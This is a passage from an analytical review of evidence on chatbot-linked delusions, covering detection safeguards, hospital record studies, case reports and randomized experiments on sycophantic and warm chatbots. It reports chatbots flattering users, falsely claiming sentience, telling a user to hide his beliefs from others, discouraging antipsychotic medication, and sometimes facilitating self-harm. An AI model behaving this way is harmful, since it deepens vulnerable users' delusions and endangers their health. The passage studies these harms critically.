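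Human reviewers could remove many false alarms before anyone acts on them, but at 800 million weekly users the imagined detector would raise about 8.5 million alarms a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 18,000 people working 40 hours a week. A second automatic detector would be cheaper. If it were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 85% of the cases flagged by both would be real, although the pair would miss 19% of true cases. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because the novelist would probably fool both.

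*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes OpenAI's most intrusive response, which is to notify a friend or relative whom an adult user has nominated. A small team reviews each case before the company sends a notice, and the notice gives a general reason without quoting the chat. These limits reduce the harm of a mistake, but the feature covers only self-harm and only people who signed up for it beforehand. It would not have helped Ms. A, who was new to ChatGPT and, as far as the case report shows, never spoke of harming herself.

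When a response is mild enough that 16 false alarms for every correct detection are acceptable, a company can often skip detection and apply the response to everyone, which is close to Rose's population strategy. Detection is most useful for moderately disruptive responses. Forcing a million users to pause for several hours would annoy them, but the hypothetical detector would limit the pause to about 10,600 of them.

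### The loss of privacy

To find the 700 people in the illustration, a company has to scan the conversations of all one million users. Detecting a *change* in someone's state also requires data on how that person usually writes and when they usually sleep.

OpenAI has begun to keep some of this context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. The notes are temporary and cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a growing delusion would not produce one unless it led to such a danger. In OpenAI's tests, users of ordinary chats had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the effect on everyday answers is small. That result is little evidence about the loss of privacy, since people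 comparing two answers can't react to a record they don't know about.

A record of someone's weak moments also creates a risk. Helberger and colleagues argue that merely holding a profile of what persuades a customer makes that customer open to manipulation, even if the company never uses it. A log of the nights when a user is sleepless and grieving would be such a profile, and the company holding it may profit when she stays online. Strict limits on who can use the log and how long it lasts would reduce this danger but also make the log less useful. If OpenAI had kept a note about Ms. A's first episode for only a month, the note would have been gone when her delusions returned.

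## Who has developed delusions while using chatbots

A safeguard based on psychiatric history can protect only people who have one. Since October 2026, there has been some hospital evidence on whether most people who become deluded while using a chatbot have such a history. The other evidence comes from case reports, a support group and a set of chat logs, and each source over-represents certain kinds of people.

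### The Vanderbilt patients

The most informative records are from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for AI-related keywords, covering 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the remaining notes by hand. This left 73 people: 28 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their psychosis worse, 17 who had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

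| | Harmful use (28 patients) | Neutral use (17) | Delusions about AI, no documented use (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a first psychotic episode | 60.7% | 17.6% | 28.6% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospitalization | 57.1% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| Past psychotropic medication | 89.3% | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| Past outpatient treatment | 85.7% | 94.1% | 78.6% |
| Past suicide attempt | 17.9% | 41.2% | 32.1% |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |

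Seventeen of the 28 patients in the first column were in a first psychotic episode, meaning clinicians recorded their chatbot use when they first came in with psychotic symptoms. A safeguard for people with known psychosis would have covered only the other 11. The sample is small, so the true share of first episodes among such patients could plausibly be from about 42% to 76%.

A safeguard for anyone with a history of psychiatric treatment would have flagged many more patients. Only three of the 28 had never taken psychotropic medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients had taken some. By the same arithmetic, at least five of the 17 had already been in a psychiatric hospital, presumably for something other than psychosis. But Bergson and colleagues don't say when the patients took the medication. If some started it only after they became psychotic, fewer than 25 could have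 been flagged in advance.

The 89.3% is also weak evidence about who is at risk, because the researchers looked in a psychiatric service, where nearly everyone had a treatment history. Among the patients who used chatbots for neutral purposes, 94.1% had taken psychotropic medication, and the three groups did not differ significantly on any of the four measures of past care. The harmed patients differed from the others in being earlier in their illness.

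Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 cases by the part the chatbot seemed to have played. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases (64.3%), become the object of a delusion in six, and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three (10.7%). One case fitted no category. The reviewers therefore attributed at most three of the 17 first episodes to a chatbot. At least seven of the 17 first-episode patients must have been in the group whose existing symptoms got worse.

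These patients do not fit a simple division between vulnerable and ordinary users. They were vulnerable because most were probably becoming ill before the chatbot made matters worse, but nobody had yet diagnosed them with psychosis. Current rules would have treated nearly all 28 as ordinary users, including those with schizophrenia.

The reviewers placed nobody in a fourth category, "coauthor", for delusions that user and chatbot develop together over many exchanges. This may be because they worked from clinical notes, without chat logs. Readers can clearly see that process in Brooks's transcript, but not in a doctor's note that a patient "was using ChatGPT a lot". The reviewers' categories also have no clinical validation.

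The study isn't limited to people who were already in treatment, because someone with no psychiatric history could enter the sample by arriving at the hospital psychotic. But it leaves out anyone who never sought care or was never diagnosed with psychosis. Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT would not have made him a case in it. The study therefore probably understates the share of people who had no psychiatric history and recovered without hospital treatment. There may also be some error in the other direction, because clinicians take a fuller history when they first meet a patient and are more likely to record that the patient talks to a chatbot.

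### The Danish records

In the Danish search of psychiatric records, Sidse Godske Olsen, Østergaard and a colleague used a similar method. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had supplied (Petrova 2026, *AI and mental health*). The terms appeared in the notes of 126 of the nearly 54,000 patients. Two readers judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of the 126. Delusions were the most common problem (11 cases), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

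The same notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness. So the records aren't evidence that chatbots mostly harm psychiatric patients, and doctors may be less likely to write down uneventful use than harm.

The Danish study is much less useful than Vanderbilt's for showing who is affected, because everyone in it was a psychiatric patient and the researchers could not publish details of individual cases without risking identifying people. It does support the idea that such harm is under-recorded, since Danish doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. In a press statement quoted by Petrova, Østergaard said that "we are only seeing the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but a low rate of recording does not show how much harm goes unrecorded.

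### Individual cases without earlier psychosis

A Danish case report from August 2026 describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He arrived at a psychiatric emergency department after contacting several politicians to offer his help. He mentioned there that some of his ideas had come up in conversations with ChatGPT, but the staff did not pursue this. He kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and it kept confirming his beliefs.

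Three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT connected his ideas to world events and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand. About six months after he left hospital, he read a newspaper article about delusions and chatbots by a journalist who had looked for Danish cases and found none. He contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist then read the full chat log.

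This case is probably the strongest published support for the view that a chatbot can mislead someone with no particular weakness. The man used no drugs and drank little, he had friends and a girlfriend, and his smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night. His use of ChatGPT had intensified before his family noticed a change in him. He and his psychiatrists are convinced that the episode would not have happened without ChatGPT.

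He may nevertheless have been vulnerable already. He was finishing a master's thesis, a close relative was dying, both his parents had recently been diagnosed with serious illnesses, and a foot injury had stopped him exercising. Uploading 200 pages of diary could itself have been an early sign of the mania his doctors eventually diagnosed. This could have been a first episode of bipolar disorder, and he had been followed for only seven months when the report was written, too short a time to tell whether he will have another.

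Other patients with no psychiatric history had more obvious risk markers. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at one event. He then slept about five hours in six nights. GPT-4o told him that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment", though it also advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. But the chatbot later discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug, so it could have prolonged his illness even if it did not help cause it.

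Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England, fell somewhere between a vulnerable user and an ordinary one. The Observer's investigation *AI Psychosis* describes how he began using xAI's chatbot Grok to look for ways to earn money from home, and was soon talking to it for hours about God and quantum mechanics. He became convinced that it was alive, stopped sleeping and was eventually detained in a psychiatric hospital. Jim had never had psychosis or mania, but he had diagnoses of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, and had briefly been addicted to heroin in his twenties. His doctors now attribute the episode to his chatbot use, but took months to make the connection.

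Petrova also mentions the widely reported case of a man, evidently Eugene Torres, who talked to a chatbot for up to 16 hours a day and came to believe he was living in a simulation. As with Brooks, the number of hours he spent talking to the chatbot stands out more than anything known about him beforehand.

No targeted safeguard now in force would have flagged any of these men before they became deluded, but it is hard to find one with no risk marker. Even the Danish student was under severe strain. Case reports make people like them seem more commonly affected than they are, because a psychiatrist has more reason to write up a surprising patient than a man with schizophrenia whose delusions now involve ChatGPT.

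### The Human Line Project

The largest collection of cases comes from the Human Line Project, a support group founded by a Canadian, Etienne Brisson, for people who have had delusional spirals and their families. By April 2026 it had gathered 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies, according to the Observer. The group has said that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness.

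That figure isn't decisive, because there are good reasons to think the members are not typical. People who have never been ill have more need of a group that can tell them what happened, since those who have had psychosis before already have an explanation for a new episode and may already have a doctor. People who remain deluded are unlikely to join, since they don't think anything went wrong. Members also report their own histories, so those with "no history" will include some people who had an undiagnosed illness.

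A moderate difference in willingness to join would be enough to produce the figure. If 30 of every 100 people who spiral had no psychiatric history, and those 30 were four times as likely to join as the other 70, they would make up 63% of the members.

The Vanderbilt figure is very different, probably mostly because one source found its cases in a support group and the other in a hospital, although the two also don't count quite the same thing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a third of all chatbot users have some psychiatric history. If 60% of the people harmed had none, a history would make someone only about 1.3 times as likely to come to harm. If instead 25 of every 28 had a history, as with medication at Vanderbilt, it would make them about 17 times as likely. Targeting safeguards by history would be nearly pointless in the first case and look very efficient in the second. The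 true ratio is likely to lie somewhere in this wide range.

### What the chatbots wrote

Neither source shows what happened in the conversations. The best evidence of that is the chat logs of 19 users studied by Moore and colleagues. They recruited some participants through an online survey and received other logs from the Human Line Project. Journalists referred several more, and some had already appeared in prominent news stories. Because the logs partly cover people already described elsewhere, they shouldn't be counted as 19 further cases.

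Many of the conversations started with ordinary requests. One user wanted career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. A third was brainstorming inventions. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half became absorbed in the idea that the AI was sentient. Two felt they had to report their discoveries to authorities, as Brooks did.

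The chatbots encouraged much of this. They attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and in 18 of the 19 logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. The exchanges that followed messages with romantic content were also more than twice as long on average. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to talk about love.

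When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users brought up violence against others, it discouraged the violence in only 16.7% of cases.

Some of these percentages are probably too high. An AI model did most of the labelling, and in a random sample of 280 judgments that Moore and colleagues compared with human ratings, the model marked the behaviour in question as present 49 times, while a majority of the human raters did so 25 times. People checked every user message about suicide or violence, so those counts are more reliable. Two of the 19 users account for nearly half of the messages, so they strongly affect the totals. The share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy is above 70% when Moore and colleagues average across users, but elsewhere they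 put it above 80%.

The logs contain very little information about the users themselves. Only four gave their age and sex. They were three men and a woman, all between 30 and 55. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses for the users. Their short summaries mention mental health problems or diagnoses for four of the 19, but others may have had a psychiatric history they never mentioned to the chatbot. The sample probably over-represents people who recovered well enough to recognize the harm and share their conversations, although it also includes the user who died by suicide. Most messages whose model is known came from GPT-4o, and newer chatbots may behave differently.

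### Comparing 0.07% with 0.013%

None of this shows how common the problem is. The closest figures are OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the Vanderbilt result of 28 patients out of 215,712, or 0.013%. The two figures measure such different things that their closeness is not evidence for either, although Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's.

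| | OpenAI | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week | Patients who had received mental health care, whether or not they used a chatbot |
| Period | One week | More than three years |
| What counts as a case | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in a conversation | A diagnosed psychotic disorder and a note of chatbot use that made it worse |
| Must the chatbot have played a part? | No | Yes |
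| Likely error | Includes false alarms and people who were already ill | Misses patients whose doctors never asked |

The difference in period alone could matter a great deal. If the same 0.07% of users showed signs every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.07%, but if each episode lasted four weeks and different people were affected each time, it would be about 0.9%. OpenAI has published nothing that would show which figure is closer to the truth.

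The choice of population matters as much. Vanderbilt's 28 cases all had a psychotic disorder, but the denominator of 215,712 also includes patients treated for anxiety, depression and other conditions. If one in fifty of those patients had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would be about 0.65% of that group, roughly fifty times the published figure. In Danish records, 38 of nearly 54,000 patients is 0.07%. This matches OpenAI's figure only by coincidence, because the Danish total includes eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and does not measure weekly use.

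OpenAI describes its estimate as an initial analysis that could change materially as its methods improve. It also estimated that 0.01% of messages show such signs. A member of its wellbeing advisory council told the Observer that the members do not know how OpenAI arrived at its figure, and that more information would be welcome.

### Why timing does not establish cause

People become psychotic for the first time every day, and a growing share of them use chatbots. If 20 in every 100,000 people have a first episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 160,000 people a year among 800 million ChatGPT users, or about 3,000 a week. Many would talk to ChatGPT about their new beliefs. Their chat logs could look much like those of people whom a chatbot had harmed, especially if ChatGPT agreed with them.

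The illness can also lead to the chatbot use. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, analyzed a survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. A screening questionnaire put 28% of them at elevated risk of psychosis, far more than will ever develop it. This group was no more likely than the rest to have tried generative AI, but its odds of intensive use, such as several times a day, were 1.7 to 2.6 times as high. Its members were also more likely to see the chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. A hospital would therefore find heavy chatbot use among many new psychosis patients even if chatbots were harmless. But the survey was taken at a single point in time, so its results are equally consistent with heavy use raising the risk.

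In one patient, delusions are known to have come before the reported chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks into treatment, he had improved little, and his parents reported that he had become more secretive. The report first describes him spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot at this point. Someone reviewing his case a year later could easily think the chatbot use came first.

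A third possibility is that something else causes both the chatbot use and the delusions. A bereaved person who can't sleep may turn to a chatbot at night because it is the only company available, and the lack of sleep may make her ill whether or not she uses it. Recovery after giving up the chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot was the cause. Shah and Morrin's patient improved under a care plan that included "no ChatGPT", but at the same time he had stopped taking drugs, was sleeping again and had been given an antipsychotic.

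Changes to the chatbots could provide better evidence, because they affect all users on the same day, whatever their state of mind. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, points to the weeks in spring 2025 when GPT-4o was at its most sycophantic. The Observer reports that the most extreme effects appeared to ease after OpenAI toned the model down, but nobody has published counts of patients before and after. Vanderbilt's records can't replace those counts. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 harmful cases after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but in those two years many more people also started using chatbots, and doctors heard about "AI psychosis" and began to ask patients about chatbot use.

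## What experiments on the general public have found

Counting patients before and after a change to a chatbot would not show which of them would have fallen ill anyway. Experiments avoid much of this problem by assigning people to chatbots at random, so that past illness, bereavement and lost sleep are about equally common in every group. The experiments so far have used members of the public, many of them recruited through the online panel Prolific, and have measured mild harms such as stubbornness after a quarrel or attachment to a chatbot. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the conflict arises because researchers compared their chatbots with different things.

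### Quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults. Their 2025 preprint covered two of these, with 1,604 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others got one that disapproved of what they had done.

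People whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel of their own judged themselves about 25% more in the right (one point on a seven-point scale) and were about 10% less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a stranger's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects were larger there. People judged themselves 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. The difference may be because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels.

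A few very suggestible people can't account for these averages. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those with the disapproving chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one. Because each letter either does one of these or doesn't, the 25-point gap means the choice of chatbot changed the letters of at least roughly a quarter of participants. That is a larger share than any estimate of people prone to delusional thinking, and far larger than the share with a psychotic disorder.

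The 25% figure is the difference between people whose chatbot said they were right and people whose chatbot said they were wrong, so either chatbot could have caused most of it. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove the validating language from each reply. In a side experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blaming someone else is a different measure from feeling in the right, but the result suggests that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving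 chatbot making people more self-critical.

### Can anyone be susceptible?

Cheng and colleagues concluded in their 2025 preprint that "anyone" can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, and in the journal version that "almost anyone" can. They base this partly on the fact that their results hardly changed when they controlled for participants' traits, such as demographics, personality and attitudes to AI.

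That fact is weaker support than it sounds. Let $T$ be 1 for people who got the sycophantic chatbot and 0 for the rest, and let $X$ be some trait, such as agreeableness. A simple model of how far in the right someone feels is

$$Y = a + bT + cX + dTX$$

Controlling for a trait means adding the term $cX$ and checking whether $b$, the effect of the chatbot, changes. In a randomized experiment, $b$ should hardly change, even if agreeable people were ten times as suggestible as everyone else, because randomization spreads the trait evenly across the groups. A difference in susceptibility would show up in $d$, the extra effect of the chatbot on people with the trait.

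Cheng and colleagues also tested for such extra effects and report two on people's judgments. Flattery had more influence on people with positive attitudes to AI in one experiment, and on people who saw the adviser as objective in another. The second result fits the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which the user is misled because she trusts the bot to be impartial. But people rated the adviser only after reading its reply, so the flattery itself may have made it look objective. A targeted safeguard would not look for either trait. The replies had the same influence whether researchers attributed them to a person or to an AI, which is a bad sign for laws that rely on telling users they are talking to software.

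Finding few extra effects doesn't show that everyone is equally susceptible, because experiments of this size often fail to detect differences in susceptibility. Suppose a trial has 340 people in each of two groups, and the chatbot's effect is 0.1 standard deviations for half the participants and 0.3 for the other half. The trial would detect that difference only about a quarter of the time.

A sample of 800 is far too small to measure effects on people with serious mental illness. If 1% of adults have a psychotic disorder at some point, the sample would contain about eight of them, or four per group. Cheng and colleagues also don't include psychiatric history in the traits they list. Their experiments are good evidence that flattery affects the judgment of people whom no policy would flag, but they can't show whether it affects vulnerable people more.

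### Political opinions and self-regard

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

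These chatbots had stronger leanings than the ones most people use. Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the same experiments is that standard models had no effect and specially instructed ones shifted attitudes only sometimes. The finding on self-regard has also not held up well. In the main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks rated themselves no higher relative to the average person than participants who used a neutral one.

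There is better support for another finding by Rathje and colleagues, that the rise in certainty came from a one-sided selection of facts, whereas validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than the amount of flattery did. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm, humanlike style changed people's judgments no more than a machine-like one. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, the choice of examples also mattered more than praise. Removing compliments without changing how a chatbot selects evidence would therefore probably do little to protect users' judgment.

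### Three weeks of advice

All these conversations were short. In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks. The topics involved plans that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical agreement could do some harm.

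People with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This is a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrow gap statistically explained much of their lower satisfaction.

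The researchers preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory. The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so the comparison is with a neutral chatbot rather than with no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt understood by others.

Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether the main effects were concentrated in people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI, and found no sign of it. They conclude that sycophancy can affect "even the median user". The evidence for this is weaker than for the apologies, because a difference of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale could come from nearly everyone shifting slightly or from 5% of people dropping by about four points.

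In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Doing so did not improve their wellbeing.

### A month with a warm chatbot

The largest of the longer trials concerns relationship-seeking behaviour, a chatbot's use of simulated emotion, self-disclosure and personal warmth to build a bond with the user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied it by altering the model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, $v$, that makes replies warmer, and added a multiple of it at one layer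 of Meta's Llama 3.1:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's normal internal state and $\lambda$ sets the dose. At $\lambda$ = +1 the chatbot was at its most relationship-seeking, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on this scale. Sycophancy rose with warmth, from 37% on a standard test at $\lambda$ = −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so the trial can't fully separate their effects.

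Of the 3,534 British adults who took part, 2,028 signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single session. The main results compare people given the warm versions with people given the cold ones over the month:

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points out of 100 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
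| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Believing that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | No significant difference (+0.04 standard deviations) |

Attachment was strongest at a dose of about 0.5, and people found the most intense version off-putting. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

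Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can come to want something more while liking it less. They sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They call this pattern a signal of dependency. Warm chatbots led to one extra case for every 23 people. Among people who also talked to the chatbot about their emotions, there was one extra case for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold version.

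The label overstates what was measured. "Wanting" was based on a single question about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, and any upward trend counted, however slight. About 68% of all participants showed such a trend, and the average rise came mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access to the chatbot.

The results for mental health are clearer. Kirk and colleagues used established questionnaires, including a four-question screen for depression and anxiety, and their estimate for emotional health rules out an average difference of much more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the gap may reflect a missed benefit more than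 direct harm.

The finding about consciousness is the closest to the beliefs in the case reports, such as James's conviction that ChatGPT was sentient. A single session had no such effect a month later. Even after a rise of five points, most participants still thought that AI is not conscious. The main paper does not report whether people who began the month lonely or depressed changed more.

### Lonely and distressed users

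*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) looked at such differences more directly. It assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But a trial with about 90 people per group would usually miss an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction.

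Guingrich and Graziano emphasize one individual difference, the desire to connect, which they measured with statements such as "I want or need someone to talk to right now". People with a stronger desire saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who did reported that it had a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. The statements describe a mood more than a fixed trait, so the result fits the view that vulnerability is a passing state. However, it is weak evidence about harm, because the measure of impact counted helpful and harmful effects alike. The researchers also didn't experimentally vary the desire to connect, so something else about these people could explain the pattern.

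Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a larger trial in 2025. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Does AI give you a warm inner glow*, 981 people used ChatGPT for a minimum time each day for a month, under nine conditions that differed in how engaging its personality was, among other things. Guingrich and Graziano cite the trial as evidence that people can become unusually attached to a chatbot, but point out that it had no control group. It therefore allows comparisons between versions of ChatGPT, but not between using ChatGPT and not using it.

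ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports on non-experimental Stanford research into users of Character.AI, in which companions seemed to reinforce loneliness, particularly among people with limited social networks. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such pattern, but they studied advice from a general chatbot over three weeks, not companions that people had chosen. People who are becoming lonelier may also be more likely to seek out a companion.

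### A sycophantic chatbot that moderated people's choices

In an experiment with 1,510 American adults, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who started on opposite sides of a question moved closer together after consulting a chatbot. If flattery pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, the two sides should have moved further apart.

Each participant faced 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money, how much tax someone owes, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, they either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary consumer chatbots, and another had instructions to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward.

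The ordinary version was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the participant's side. When the researchers put the same opening messages to 102 other models, every one of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The measure of its effect is how far apart the two sides end up, in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot:

| Condition | Arguments favouring the participant's side | Gap between the two sides' choices |
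|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot closed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. On questions with a correct answer, it also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would grow. (The survey used a slightly different measure for the three yes-or-no decisions, on which the gap shrank by 0.13.)

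The effect was similar for moral and non-moral decisions and for simple and complex ones. The two sides moved closer together on 25 of the 30 decisions. They moved apart by an even marginally significant amount only on how much to pay for two bags of coffee. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, the opposite of what one would expect if regular use made people easier to mislead. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users have learned to discount the flattery.

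### Why the results differ

The most important difference is the comparison group. The last two rows of the table compare a more sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, roughly as Cheng and colleagues did, and show that the extra sycophancy drives people apart by about 0.18 standard deviations. The first row shows that even the more sycophantic chatbot left people about where they would have been without it. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, because sycophancy makes a chatbot's advice worse, but the advice can still be better than none.

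Safeguard decisions need both comparisons: the one with no chatbot to decide whether adults should have access to chatbots at all, and the one between chatbots to decide whether regulators should limit sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann agree with the others on the comparison between chatbots.

The kind of question matters too. A chatbot can help with a tax calculation because it can do the calculation itself. The suggested first message in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also described the problem fairly before giving the user's leaning. In a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side's account and has few facts to add. Even when a question has a correct answer, a chatbot can flatter the user instead of correcting them, as happened with Brooks's mathematics. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more to confirm people's leanings on matters closer to their identity.

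These experiments also measured decisions, many with real money at stake, while most of the other results are ratings of attitudes and intentions. Someone who reports feeling less inclined to apologize may still apologize. But making decisions about small sums after three minutes of advice is very different from confiding in a chatbot about a marriage for a month.

The experiments also gave mixed results on whether people want more flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them. The other two offered little or no validation. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which already offered plenty of validation. People seem to like about as much flattery as they now get,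 so companies have little commercial reason to increase it and some reason not to remove it.

### Hours of use and rare breakdowns

None of these trials came close to the amount of use in the severe cases.

| Trial | Contact with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | One conversation of eight turns |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Six or seven conversations of about three minutes |
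| Ibrahim and colleagues | Twelve conversations over three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | About 2 to 3 hours over four weeks |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 3.5 hours over three weeks |

Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in less than three weeks, around a hundred times as long as Kirk and colleagues' participants spent in a month. Most participants also had their topics and session lengths set for them, so they could not talk all night about one idea. If that pattern of use causes the harm, these trials would not have produced it.

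The experiments were also too small to reliably detect rare events. If a month with a chatbot caused a breakdown in one person in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would have only an 18% chance of including one. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, and people pressed it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about common harms, but harm could still have a rate of up to about one in 670, and someone with a growing delusion might not think anything was wrong. People who become unwell may also stop taking part.

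Longer studies exist, but they are not experiments. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey on loneliness by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn that followed 2,149 people for 12 months. Participants chose how much to use chatbots.

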